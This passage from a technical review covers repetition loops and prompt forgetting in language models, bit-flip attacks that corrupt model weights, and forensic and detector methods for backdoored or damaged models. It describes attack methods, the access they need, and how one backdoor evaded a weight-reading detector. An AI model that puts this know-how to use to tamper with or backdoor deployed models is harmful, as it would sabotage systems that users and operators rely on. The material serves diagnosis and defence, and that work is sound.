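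The evidence for generated text is less consistent. Disabling the top induction heads just as a repetition began sharply reduced the number of repetitive outputs, but disabling random heads also helped somewhat. Disabling a larger fraction of induction heads brought repetition back. Disabling repetition neurons in the last layers reduced repetition by up to 40 percent but impaired the model's ability to recognize patterns. Disabling those in the middle layers also reduced repetition and left that ability largely intact.

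### A signal in the first layers

Earlier research, including *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), had mostly located repetition features in the middle and late layers. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the problem in much earlier layers. It mainly studied models that take both images and text, and used altered images or prompts to force these models into loops.

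Their method records what attention and the MLP add to the residual stream in each layer. It compares these contributions at positions one repeat apart and looks for layers where the differences are unusually small and stable compared with normal output. It picked layers 0 to 3 for looping outputs and layers 9 to 18 for normal ones. Outputs from harmless requests for repetitive text looked much like normal outputs, so the signal doesn't simply reflect repeated words.

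Weakening selected entries of the residual stream in the chosen layer reduced loop rates by 57 percent on average, though the effect varied widely. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the loop rate fell from 100 percent to zero for altered images, but only to 60 percent for one kind of altered prompt.

Zhang and colleagues then tested cause and effect using pairs of prompts that differed only in the attacker's added ending. In the first layer, they replaced the selected entries in the looping run with values from the normal run, and did the reverse by adding the difference between the two runs to the normal run.

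| Run | Entries changed | Outputs that loop | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | None | 100% | 4,096 |
| Attacked | Selected entries restored | 20% | 828 |
| Attacked | Random entries restored | 60% | 2,462 |
| Normal | None | 0% | 11 |
| Normal | Difference added to selected entries | 0% | 2 |
| Normal | Difference added to random entries | 0% | 11 |

Restoring the selected entries stopped most loops, so those entries contributed to the failure. Injecting the difference into a normal run disrupted the output but never recreated the repetition, so the entries were not enough to cause a loop by themselves. The loop rates are all multiples of 20 percent, so the test may have used as few as five prompts. Restoring early values may also have stopped loops by erasing traces of the attacker's text, in which case the entries might be better evidence about the attack than about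 repetition.

Zhang and colleagues don't settle whether attention or the MLP creates the signal. They attribute it to early MLP computation in one passage and to early attention in another. Suppressing the attention output in an early layer reduced loops with less harm to normal answers than suppressing the MLP output, but the signal was often strongest just after the first MLP.

### Attention or MLPs as the cause

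The two accounts overlap. A loop that depends on earlier copies must involve attention, but the MLPs may still determine whether the information attention retrieves affects the output. The accounts differ on whether it is attention or the MLPs that behave abnormally when a loop begins.

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), often cited for the attention account, argues that induction heads come to dominate the output and leave other heads little influence. An author withdrew the paper in December 2025, so it is weak support. The head experiments by Doan and colleagues are better evidence, but they identified induction heads using repeated random tokens. Mahaut and Franzon showed that how the repetition arises can matter. They compared the same repeated text when it followed ordinary writing and when the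 prompt contained two copies of it. One head strongly promoted the repetition in the first case and suppressed it in the second. Tests that use artificial repeats may therefore miss the heads that cause a spontaneous loop.

*Tree-Ising* (2026) describes a direction in the residual stream of Qwen3.5-0.8B that stays active during loops. An earlier project traced this direction to the MLP output matrices of layers 15 and 19. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that the core of an edit against endless reasoning works like a constant vector added to the residual stream. However, an edit that stops a loop shows only where the loop can be interrupted, not where it began. Attention heads can also protect against looping, since *Keel* (2026) reports an edit that reduced loops by making one head's output 50 percent stronger.

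A component's behavior during a loop is equally poor evidence of what caused it. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* tested an edit that removed the directions that four attention heads wrote most strongly on looping tokens. The edit brought no clear benefit on new problems, where accuracy changed by −4.8 percentage points (uncertainty range −12.9 to +3.2).

A better experiment would use a model that loops after a known weight change, together with a trusted copy that doesn't. Both would read the same text, ending just before the first repeat, and the researchers would measure how likely each model is to begin it. They would then restore one part of the damaged model's computation at a time, using values recorded from the trusted copy:

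| Restored in the damaged model | If moved attention causes the loop | If MLP output causes the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Attention shares only | The repeat becomes unlikely | The repeat stays likely |
| MLP outputs only, with attention shares held at their damaged values | The repeat stays likely | The repeat becomes unlikely |

If each change prevents the repeat on its own, the loop probably needs both components, as in the sequence Doan and colleagues propose. If neither does, the problem may be the information the heads carry, or either component could cause the repeat without the other. Running the same test after five copies would distinguish starting a loop from sustaining it, because a component that matters only at that point can't have started the loop. Restoring random heads and neurons would show how much an arbitrary disturbance reduces repetition.

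The equally important reverse test imposes the damaged model's attention shares on the trusted copy. If the copy then repeats, those shares are sufficient to cause the loop. The injection experiment by Zhang and colleagues came closest to this test and produced no repetition. None of these studies included the full comparison on a loop caused by changed weights.

### Loops and answers that never end

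An answer can reach its length limit without looping, either because the model is working through a long problem or because a weight change has suppressed the end-of-sequence token and the model keeps writing new text. *Tree-Ising* counts a cut-off answer as a loop if most eight-token sequences in its last 2,000 tokens appeared earlier in the answer.

Reducing loops does not always produce finished answers. *Keel* reports that before an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, 48.3 percent of answers reached the length limit, including 37.8 percent that were looping. After the edit, 39.8 percent reached the limit and 5.9 percent were looping. The drop in looping was mostly offset by a rise in answers that ran on without looping, from 10.5 to 33.9 percent, and accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points. Higher temperatures have a similar drawback. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* found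 that they largely removed loops from the small OpenThinker models, but the answers remained much longer than those of the larger model.

A short answer can also contain a loop. When Zhang and colleagues imposed a stricter length limit on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, its average output under the image attack fell from 4,096 tokens to 62, but the loop rate stayed at 100 percent. Detectors can miss loops if the repeated block is longer than the span they check. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* found many repeated blocks longer than 64 tokens, the default range over which its server penalized repetition. The tight-loop detector used on the Gemma 4 models stops at 40 tokens, so it could miss such blocks.

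## Measured damage from small changes to stored weights

Seven studies published between 2024 and 2026 measured how flipping between one and a few dozen stored bits affects a language model. None compared attention shares before and after the change. Most report the location of the changed weights or the damaged model's output, which helps narrow down how the damage spread.

### Collapse after one to three flips

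Das and colleagues flipped three bits in the weights of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 67.3 percent to zero. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 12 to about 470,000. A model that gave every token in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of only about 128,000, the number of tokens in that vocabulary. The damaged model did worse because it gave high probability to the wrong tokens.

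It took about 960 million random flips to do comparable damage. Coarser number formats made the attack harder. Attacking a 4-bit version of the same model took 28 chosen flips, and attacking a smaller model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 took 45,811.

Das and colleagues illustrate their method, AttentionBreaker, with a flipped bit in a query matrix that distorts attention, but their experiments measured only prediction error, perplexity and accuracy. They narrowed the search to 5,872 weights in one matrix before finding the final three. The paper doesn't name the matrix, but we can infer that it was probably in an MLP, because 5,872 is 0.01 percent of 58.7 million, the number of weights in each MLP matrix of Llama 3 8B, and is not a round fraction of any attention matrix in the model.

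A recovery experiment shows that much of the harm came from the wrong values in the three flipped weights rather than from the loss of the original values. Das and colleagues trained the damaged model on arithmetic word problems, but its accuracy on them stayed at zero. When they set the flipped weights to zero before the same training, accuracy recovered to 79.1 percent, compared with 85.2 percent before the attack.

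In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) flipped only one bit and kept the altered weight within its layer's normal range, so the damage did not depend on an enormous number. In 16-bit versions of seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the most damaging flip they found reduced accuracy to zero on both MMLU and a test of whether a text is positive or negative. They scored each flip on 100 questions and reported the most damaging result from three searches, so these results describe the worst case rather than a typical fault.

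Llama 3.1 8B had at least 52 bits that, when flipped individually, could each push its MMLU score below the level of guessing. Flips confined to 8-bit weights did this less reliably. In Gemma 3 12B, no single flip in an 8-bit weight was enough, and reaching the lowest scores took five to seven flips.

Most of the harmful bits in Llama 3.1 8B were in the matrix that writes layer 1's MLP output to the residual stream. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix, they found 18 more harmful flips, mostly in the corresponding matrix of layer 0. The super weights described earlier are in the same kind of matrix, and in three older models they belong to neurons that create the attention sink. A flip there could therefore disturb attention throughout the later layers without changing any attention matrix, but Guo and colleagues did not check whether it did. In Gemma 3 12B, the harmful bits clustered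 in layers 11 to 17, so damage to an early sink neuron would not explain every case.

### What a score of zero means

A model that guesses on a four-option test should score about 25 percent, so a score of zero suggests that it has stopped giving usable answers. The score doesn't show whether the model writes gibberish, leaves a blank or changes the subject. In the November 2026 study discussed earlier in connection with repeated line breaks, Wang and colleagues recorded the model's most likely first token as well as its accuracy, which helps explain such scores.

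They tested 64 bits from each of five search methods, one bit at a time, in 8-bit versions of the affected matrices. The search left out the output matrix and the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. The bits chosen by the AttentionBreaker method gave these results on 1,140 MMLU questions:

| Model | Accuracy before the flip | Flips that cost under 10% of it | Flips that cost 10–50% | Flips that cost at least 50% |
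|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.1% | 0 | 63 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 1 | 1 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 64 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 2 appears much sturdier than Mistral here partly because falling to the level of guessing removes a smaller share of its original accuracy, about 47 percent compared with about 61 percent for Mistral. Both models could therefore be guessing and still appear in different columns. Gemma 2 did hold up better, although another search method found three bits that, when changed, reduced its accuracy by at least half.

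For 60 of the 64 flips in Llama 2, the most likely first token was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90 percent of questions. The accuracy figures are too high for a test that requires the model to produce the right letter, so the scoring evidently compared only the four options. If the model had been required to produce the letter, it would have scored close to zero. Differences in scoring rules may therefore explain some of the gap between "near chance" and "total collapse" in this literature.

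In 53 of those 64 cases, the first token was the same on more than half of the questions, most often a line break or a blank. This is a crude swap test, showing that the first token usually stayed the same when the question changed. But the model might still have used the question in later tokens, which the test doesn't cover. It also doesn't measure repetition loops, which occur within a single answer.

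Accuracy can also fail to reveal this kind of damage. Flipping at least 14 bits chosen by a different search method made Llama 2 give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions, but reduced its accuracy by less than 10 percent.

### Fluent text with wrong answers

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, set out to make a model fail without making its text look damaged. They searched for flips that reduce the sum of two terms:

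$$L = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in K} p(t \mid x, i)\Big)^2 + \text{perplexity}$$

$p(t \mid x, i)$ is the probability of token $t$ at position $i$ of the answer to question $x$, and $K$ is the set of words that carry the content of the original answer, such as "Everest" and "Himalayas". Reducing the first term makes those words less likely, while reducing the second keeps the text predictable and therefore usually fluent.

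They made 50 flips in an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B and asked GPT-4o to rate how natural the answers sounded, from 0 to 100. Accuracy and naturalness come from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and perplexity from Wikipedia text:

| What the search aimed for | Accuracy | Naturalness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 65.7% | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| Unlikely content words and fluent text | 7.6% | 63.0 | 60.4 |
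| Unlikely content words only | 0% | 8.5 | 22,000 |
| Fluent text only | 63.1% | 65.2 | 14.1 |

Fluent output is therefore weak evidence that a model's weights are intact. Accuracy also fell from 74.8 to 12.6 percent on trivia questions and from 49.3 to 5.1 percent on reading comprehension, although the search had used only two simple questions. For comparison, Xu and colleagues ran the AttentionBreaker search on the same model with the same number of flips. The altered model produced strings of code fragments and symbols, which GPT-4o rated zero.

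The published examples show different kinds of failure. When asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the damaged model named Mauna Kea in Hawaii. The answer fits the question, and it is correct if height is measured from the mountain's base on the sea floor. When asked for the boiling point of water, the model wrote that it was hoping for something like "0.7C or 1.2C", which is wrong but still about temperature. When asked about the theory of relativity, it wrote that the text of "these paragraphs" was a bit more complicated, a reply that could have followed almost any question.

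Only the last reply looks like prompt forgetting. In the other two, the model seems to have used the question but lost access to the right answer. The search could choose bits in the query, key, value and output matrices as well as in the MLPs, and Xu and colleagues did not measure attention, so it is unknown whether the damage came through attention, the MLPs or both.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) also published answers from damaged models in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* They flipped bits in Qwen and DeepSeek models stored as .gguf files, a format that stores a whole model in a single file. One model named a nonexistent "Catharina Evelyn Harry" as the author of the Harry Potter books. Another got stuck in a repetition loop, listing the Atlantic, Pacific, Indian and "Western" Oceans again and again.

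A third, asked to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, only repeated the question. Copying the question depends entirely on the prompt, so this isn't a case of forgetting it, although someone skimming the outputs might class it as one.

The study attributes many failures to attention, but on weak evidence. Its "attention" category refers to the part of the file where the flipped bit was stored, and the experiments did not measure where any head attended. The paper is also inconsistent about which flips did the most damage. It states that flips in the output layer hurt overall performance most, but it reports the lowest accuracy for flips in the MLPs (18.3 percent, compared with 24.3 percent for the output layer and 29.3 percent for attention). The setup describes units of 500 flips, so it is unclear whether these averages reflect single flips.

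In the paper's published example of a model saying that humans should be exterminated after one flip, the user had asked it to explain why humanity ought to be exterminated. The flip seems to have made the model go along with a harmful premise rather than raise the idea unprompted, although the abstract describes the output as a reply to ordinary queries.

### Two sign flips and a loop

In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) changed only the signs of weights. Flipping two signs in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model, cut its accuracy on 50 competition mathematics problems from 78 percent to zero. With so few problems, the true accuracy after the flips could be a few percent, but it clearly fell sharply. After 27 random sign flips in the first five layers, the same model still scored 70 percent.

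Both weights were in MLPs, one in layer 1 and one in layer 3. Each was in the matrix through which one of the model's many experts writes to the residual stream.

Earlier experiments found that sign flips usually do little harm, so the size of the weight matters here. For a trained model, a small change $\Delta$ to one weight raises the prediction error by approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}H\Delta^2$, where $H$ measures how sharply the error curves around that weight's trained value. Setting a weight $w$ to zero and reversing its sign then have these effects:

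$$\text{set to zero: } \tfrac{1}{2}Hw^2, \qquad \text{reverse the sign: } \tfrac{1}{2}H(2w)^2 = 2Hw^2$$

Reversing a weight's sign is therefore about four times as harmful as removing the weight, and the harm grows with the square of the weight's size. The approximation holds only for small changes. It helps explain why reversing or removing large weights is more dangerous, but it can't be used to predict how badly a model will fail.

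With two flips, the model repeated "I'm going to help you with the solution." With four flips chosen by another method, it repeated "I am a student". Both outputs are repetition loops. Neither sentence mentions the problem in the prompt, so the model may also have stopped using the prompt. Galil and colleagues present these outputs as examples and don't report how often the model looped or the results of a swap test.

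Galil and colleagues' best evidence about attention comes from another experiment on the same model, in which they flipped a single exponent bit in one expert. The model used that expert to process the prompt but not to generate the first several tokens of its answer, yet the answer was gibberish from the start. They suggest that the damage spread forward through attention. The inference is sound because only attention carries information between tokens.

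Attention may not have moved to the wrong tokens. The damaged expert would have altered both the keys and the values of the prompt tokens in later layers, so the heads may have attended to the usual tokens but read corrupted values from them. Imposing the original model's attention shares on the damaged model, as in the GPT-J experiment, would show whether a shift in attention mattered.

### Endless output from one row of weights

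In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) caused a failure by changing only the weights used to score the end-of-sequence token. This is the clearest case of a failure that doesn't require changing an attention matrix.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in $W_o$, the matrix that turns the latest token's vector $h$ into the final scores, called logits. If $\Delta W$ is the change to the end-of-sequence row, the new logits are

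$$l'_{\text{end}} = (W_o[\text{end}] + \Delta W)\cdot h, \qquad l'_v = W_o[v]\cdot h \;\text{ for every other token } v$$

By this point every attention head has already run, so $h$ is the same as in the intact model. Only one logit changes, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two other tokens $u$ and $v$ stays the same:

$$\frac{p'(u)}{p'(v)} = \frac{e^{l_u}}{e^{l_v}} = \frac{p(u)}{p(v)}$$

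Suppose an undamaged model has just written "Charles Darwin." and gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 95 percent, "He" 3 percent and all other tokens combined 2 percent. If damage lowers the end-of-sequence logit by 10, that token's probability falls below 0.1 percent, while "He" rises to about 60 percent and the other tokens to about 40. The model still retains the question, and the relative odds of "He" and the other tokens are unchanged, but it starts another sentence because stopping has become so unlikely.

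If the program always picks the most probable token, the damaged model writes the same text as the intact one until the intact one stops. A single flip can keep suppressing the end-of-sequence token after that point. The flip changes one weight by a fixed amount $\delta$, which changes that token's logit by $\delta$ times the matching entry of $h$, so the suppression continues at every step if that entry stays large and keeps its sign.

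Yan and colleagues tested ten 8-bit models on 100 prompts, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. One to four flips made between 90 and 100 percent of the answers run to the limit:

| Model | Flips | Average length before | Average length after | Answers that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 260 | 2,048 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1 | 265 | 2,013 | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 250 | 2,033 | 99% |
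| Vicuna 7B | 2 | 215 | 1,874 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 4 | 384 | 2,034 | 99% |

At a temperature of 1.0, the share for Llama 3 8B fell to 71 percent. A constant chance of stopping of about 1 in 5,000 at each token after the usual length would produce that result. Lower temperatures make such unlikely tokens even rarer, which fits the 100 percent rate at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.3.

Many of the outputs turned into loops. Llama 3 correctly named Paris as the capital of France, described the city and then began repeating the same praise. Vicuna listed countries of the western hemisphere, then repeated many of them under new numbers. Samantha, another 7-billion-weight model, kept adding good wishes. Qwen1.5 1.8B finished explaining what a motherboard does, generated an unprompted question about rocks and an answer, then repeated both.

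The model answered the original question at the start of that last output, but someone who saw only the end could mistake it for prompt forgetting. Yan and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred.

The model still uses attention to copy its earlier text in these loops, but the heads behave as undamaged heads would with the same context. To check for this kind of damage, one could run the whole output through a trusted copy of the model and compare attention shares. The shares should match at every token, apart from rounding, because the two models differ only in the final row.

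The one exception is models that use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors, where the change would also alter the vector of any end-of-sequence token already in the context.

How a model fails depends on which weights change. Yan and colleagues ran another search with the same goal but let it flip bits anywhere in the model. The altered models' outputs often contained meaningless symbols, and Vicuna's average answer shrank to three tokens.

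### The access each attack requires

The studies assume very different attackers. Most of the attacks require detailed knowledge of the model, which anyone can get if its weights are public, and all require some way to alter the running copy.

| Study | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | The model's weights | Reach the memory that holds them, with elevated privileges |
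| Guo and colleagues | The weights, and how errors on sample questions depend on them | Flip one chosen bit |
| Wang and colleagues | The weights of the public model | Flip the same bit in a deployed copy or a model built on it |
| Xu and colleagues | The model's design and weights | Flip chosen bits on a device without error-correcting memory |
| Galil and colleagues | The stored weights, but no data | Write to those weights |
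| Yan and colleagues (*BitHydra*) | The model's design and weights | Run an ordinary program on the same server |
| Yan and colleagues (.gguf files) | The location of a vulnerable bit | Use a low-privilege account that can run programs on the machine |

Only the .gguf study reports flipping the bits in physical memory. It targeted a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, and the fastest flip took 31.7 seconds. In the other studies, the researchers assumed that an attacker could make the changes and measured their effect on the model.

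Many models run from graphics memory rather than a computer's main memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed that an attacker can flip bits there too. They produced eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, and a single flip in an image-recognition model could cut its accuracy from about 80 percent to less than 1 percent. They did not test language models, so their result shows that such flips are possible but not how they affect attention. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium also demonstrated altered weights in a running system.

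### Outcomes and evidence about attention

Weight changes can redirect attention, as the GPT-J edit showed. AI agents have also redirected an attention head by editing its weights directly. No one has tested whether bit flips also redirect attention. In the table, "examples" means the researchers published sample outputs without a rate.

| Study | Wrong answers | Incoherence | Endless output | Loops | Redirected attention shown? |
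|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, in fluent text | Little | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, for some flips | High perplexity for some flips | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Yan and colleagues (.gguf files) | Yes | Examples | Not measured | One example | No, despite flips in attention weights |
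| Das and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | No, despite the method's name |
| Yan and colleagues (*BitHydra*) | Not measured | Little | Yes | Examples | No, and the failure doesn't require it |
| Galil and colleagues | Yes | One example | Not measured | Examples | No, though damage probably spread through attention |

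## Finding the cause in a model that forgets or loops

When a model forgets its prompt or starts to loop, its weights may be intact. Settings, software and defects in the published model can cause the same symptoms, and they are quicker to check than the weights. If none of them explains the failure, the best tool is a trusted copy, one known to hold the weights the model's maker published.

### Ordinary causes

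The tester should first check the exact tokens the model received. Chat models are trained on text with special markers around the user's message, so a model with undamaged weights may still answer badly or fail to end its answer if the program uses the wrong prompt template. The tokens also show whether the program cut the question from the context.

The next step is to check the sampling settings. Always taking the most probable token makes loops more likely, but the usual remedy, a repetition penalty, can also cause problems. It makes tokens less probable once they have appeared. When Lazaridis and colleagues set the penalty to 1.30 in one Gemma 4 model, 22 of 30 answers to a programming prompt ran to the length limit with increasingly broken code. The model also wrote "I cannot help with thus" because the penalty had made the usual wording less likely. A penalty of 1.15 left the code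 unaffected. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which stronger penalties suppress loops but degrade formatting and fluency. Raising the penalty to stop a loop may therefore create new symptoms that look like damaged weights.

If the failing model is compressed, the tester can run the uncompressed version on the same prompts. If that version works, the cause could be the rounding or later damage to the compressed file. To find out which, the tester can compress a trusted copy with the same tool and see whether the new file also fails. Deleting entries from the KV cache can also cause failures, so the tester should check whether the problem persists with a full cache.

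Finally, the defect may already be in the published model. Some Gemma and Qwen models loop as released, and how often they loop can depend on a single setting. One Gemma 4 model, asked to list the episodes of *The Wire*, looped in 5 of 8 attempts with its reasoning mode on and in none with it off.

### Comparing failure rates

The trusted copy should run on the same prompts as the suspect model, with the same settings, software and hardware. Software alone can affect whether a model loops. Lazaridis and colleagues found two answers that looped in one program for running models but not in another, although the weights were the same. If the trusted copy fails on one machine but works on another, the first machine or its software is probably at fault.

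If the suspect loops on every prompt and the trusted copy never does, a handful of runs is enough. Smaller differences need some arithmetic. Suppose the trusted copy loops in 46 of 384 runs, which is the combined result Lazaridis and colleagues got for four published Gemma 4 models on new prompts. That is a rate $p$ of 12.0 percent. If the suspect has the same true rate, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of

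$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.120 \times 0.880}{384}} \approx 0.0234$$

Two standard errors are 4.7 percentage points, or 18 runs, so the suspect would have to loop in about 64 runs. Using each copy's own rate raises the figure to 66. Chance alone produces a difference of at least two standard errors, in either direction, in about one comparison in 20.

Pairing the runs can make the test more sensitive. Each prompt and random seed goes to both copies, and the tester counts how often the two outcomes differ. In this invented example, the suspect loops in 56 runs:

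| | Trusted copy loops | Trusted copy doesn't loop |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect loops | 44 | 12 |
| Suspect doesn't loop | 2 | 326 |

An excess of 10 loops is about 1.1 standard errors if the runs are not paired. Pairing removes the 370 pairs with matching outcomes from the comparison and reduces the standard error of the excess to $\sqrt{12+2}$, or 3.7 runs, so the same excess is 2.7 standard errors. If the two copies were equally prone to looping, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur in about 1.3 percent of such tests.

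The gain from pairing depends on how often the copies agree. Some prompts cause loops far more often than others, and testing both copies on the same prompts removes that source of variation. Sharing a seed may help less, because once the copies choose different tokens, they are reading different texts and the same random numbers no longer lead to the same choices. Even identical copies can diverge if a busy server adds numbers in a different order. Running the trusted copy twice shows how much disagreement to expect from this alone.

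For prompt forgetting, the tester can compare the two copies' swap-test distances instead of counting failures.

### Comparing the weights

Subtracting the trusted copy's weights from the suspect model's reveals every change. A file hash is quicker, but it shows only that something in the file has changed. The tester should read the suspect model's weights from memory while it is running, because a bit flip in memory doesn't change the file on disk. Both copies must use the same number format, or rounding will create millions of small differences.

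*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses such a comparison to look for tampering. For each matrix, it computes the difference from the reference, looks for unusual rows and checks whether a few simple patterns account for most of the change. An altered version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, differed little from its reference overall, so a summary of the whole model could easily have hidden its most extreme row, which had a score 226 standard deviations from the average.

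The pattern of weight changes can point to their source. A flipped bit changes one stored number, quantization slightly changes almost all of them, and a hand edit to an MLP neuron typically changes one row or column. But the pattern doesn't show which change caused the failure, and experiments with super weights showed that it isn't necessarily the largest one.

### Restoration tests

A restoration test puts the original weights back into part of the failing model and checks whether the failure stops. For example, a model with 28 layers and seven matrices in each (query, key, value and output, plus three in the MLP) has 196 of these matrices. If all of them have changed but only one causes the failure, the tester can restore 98. If the failure stops, the cause is among those 98; otherwise, it is among the rest. Repeating the test on half of the remaining candidates each time identifies the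 matrix in at most eight tests.

When a model fails only some of the time, each test needs many runs. If each test has a 5 percent chance of giving the wrong answer, all eight will be right only 66 percent of the time. It helps to find a prompt on which the suspect model always fails and the trusted copy never does.

Halving also assumes that a single change is to blame. If two changes interact, it can go wrong in different ways:

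| Changes A and B | Restoring only A | Restoring only B | What halving finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A causes the failure | Failure stops | Failure continues | A |
| The failure needs both | Failure stops | Failure stops | One of them, while the other goes unnoticed |
| Either causes the failure alone | Failure continues | Failure continues | Possibly a harmless matrix |

In the last row, if A and B fall into different halves at the first step, every later test leaves one of them in place, so the failure never stops and the search ends at whichever matrix remains. One more test, restoring only that matrix, would reveal the mistake.

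The reverse test, which is just as useful, is to add the suspected weight change to the trusted copy of the model and check whether the failure appears. If change A causes the failure only in combination with change B, adding A alone won't produce it. If either change is enough, the failure will appear when each is added by itself.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, ran a similar search on undamaged models. They paired a base model with a version trained to follow instructions and moved the trained weights of one attention head or MLP neuron at a time into the base model. Their score, adapted here to a damaged model, is the fraction of the difference that each swap recovers:

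$$\text{recovery} = \frac{F(\text{part restored}) - F(\text{damaged})}{F(\text{trusted}) - F(\text{damaged})}$$

In that study, $F$ measured how closely an internal vector pointed in a direction associated with following the instruction. For a model that forgets its prompt, $F$ could instead be the distance from the swap test. Either score can show a partial repair that a yes-or-no test would miss.

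On a task that required an answer in capital letters, no single neuron accounted for the behavior, but disabling a relatively small group of early neurons made it collapse abruptly. Halving could fail badly if such a group were damaged, because restoring half of the group might not help at all.

Testing every neuron separately is slow. With three graphics cards, it took Sun and colleagues about 25 hours for a model with 3 billion weights and more than five days for one with 8 billion. They also tried a shortcut that estimates the effect of each swap from the slope of $F$:

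$$F(\text{part restored}) - F(\text{damaged}) \approx \sum_p \Delta\theta_p \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p}$$

Here $\Delta\theta_p$ is the change that restoring weight $p$ would make. The shortcut took about six seconds for either model. Of the 1,000 neurons it ranked highest, 80 percent were in the exact top 1,000 for the smaller model, but only 53 percent were for the larger one. The shortcut assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the weight, which is reasonable for the small changes made by training but not for a bit flip that multiplies a weight by $2^{128}$. Restoring whole matrices is safer for that kind of damage.

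### Comparing attention head by head

To compare attention, the tester gives both copies the same text and records every head's attention shares. The text can be a failed answer cut off just before the failure begins.

The tester should also record the vectors that enter each layer. Up to the first changed weight, both copies compute the same numbers, apart from rounding, so the earliest difference limits where that change can be:

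| Vectors entering the layer | Head's attention shares | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | A changed query or key weight, or a changed normalization gain |
| Same | Same, but the head's output differs | A changed value or output weight |
| Different | Different | Possibly only a consequence of an earlier change |
| Different | Same | Earlier damage that doesn't affect where this head reads |

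The third row will usually be the most common. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fault in an early MLP could change attention in nearly a thousand heads whose own weights are intact. Ranking heads by how much their attention moved would then list many affected heads but not the MLP that caused the changes.

The capital-letters task shows that finding an important head does not necessarily identify the cause of a behavior. Heads in the instruction-trained model gave much more attention to the instruction than the same heads in the base model did, and disabling a few of the important ones sharply reduced performance. Yet restoring those heads alone recovered little, while restoring certain neurons in earlier layers recovered much more. Sun and colleagues concluded that the heads collect and pass on a signal that the earlier neurons create. However, because several heads can share keys and values, they replaced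 only each head's query and output weights, so the test may have missed some of the heads' contribution.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap in models with a backdoor that makes them switch languages when a prompt contains a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into simpler components called features. Some features in the attention and MLP outputs identified these prompts almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the language switch. Removing certain residual stream features could stop it.

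A difference in attention therefore suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. To check, the tester can replace the suspect model's attention shares with the trusted copy's, as in the GPT-J experiment, and see whether the failure stops.

### Reading weights without a trusted copy

Without a trusted copy of the weights, a tester can still check them for impossible or extreme values. This can reveal a flip in a top exponent bit, but a flipped bit in an eight-bit integer is much harder to spot. Answers and token probabilities recorded while the model was working correctly can partly substitute for the copy, since the tester can repeat the same prompts and look for a change.

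Several recent detectors examine weights directly, but they are designed to find backdoors introduced by training. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes two that examine LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that adjust a model. One uses the changes to the query and value matrices in every layer, while the other calculates 20 statistics from a single layer. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that its detector perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Adapters are an easier case than a flipped bit inside a full model, because an adapter stores the change separately from the original weights and a flipped bit leaves no such record.

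*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered a word of a backdoor's secret trigger from the weights of a full model without running it. The method worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed for all 16 made by an attacker who knew which layers the method reads and kept the backdoor training out of them. It also wouldn't help with a random fault, which has no trigger word to find.

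### Detectors of abnormal attention

Other detectors monitor attention while the model runs. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes a pattern that many of them rely on, called attention focus drifting. In one backdoored text classifier, a head that normally attended to "brilliant" in a film review switched to "entirely" when that word was the trigger. Without the trigger, its attention looked normal. Lyu also trained models with backdoors that manipulate attention directly, and simple averages of attention didn't clearly separate these models from clean ones.

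Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) use this pattern in *AtPatch* to repair a model while it is running. They first search for the smallest input change that reliably triggers the wrong answer, which gives them pairs of clean and triggered inputs. They then train a small network on these pairs to recognize tokens that receive abnormal attention. The network processes one layer at a time, using attention shares averaged over all the layer's heads.

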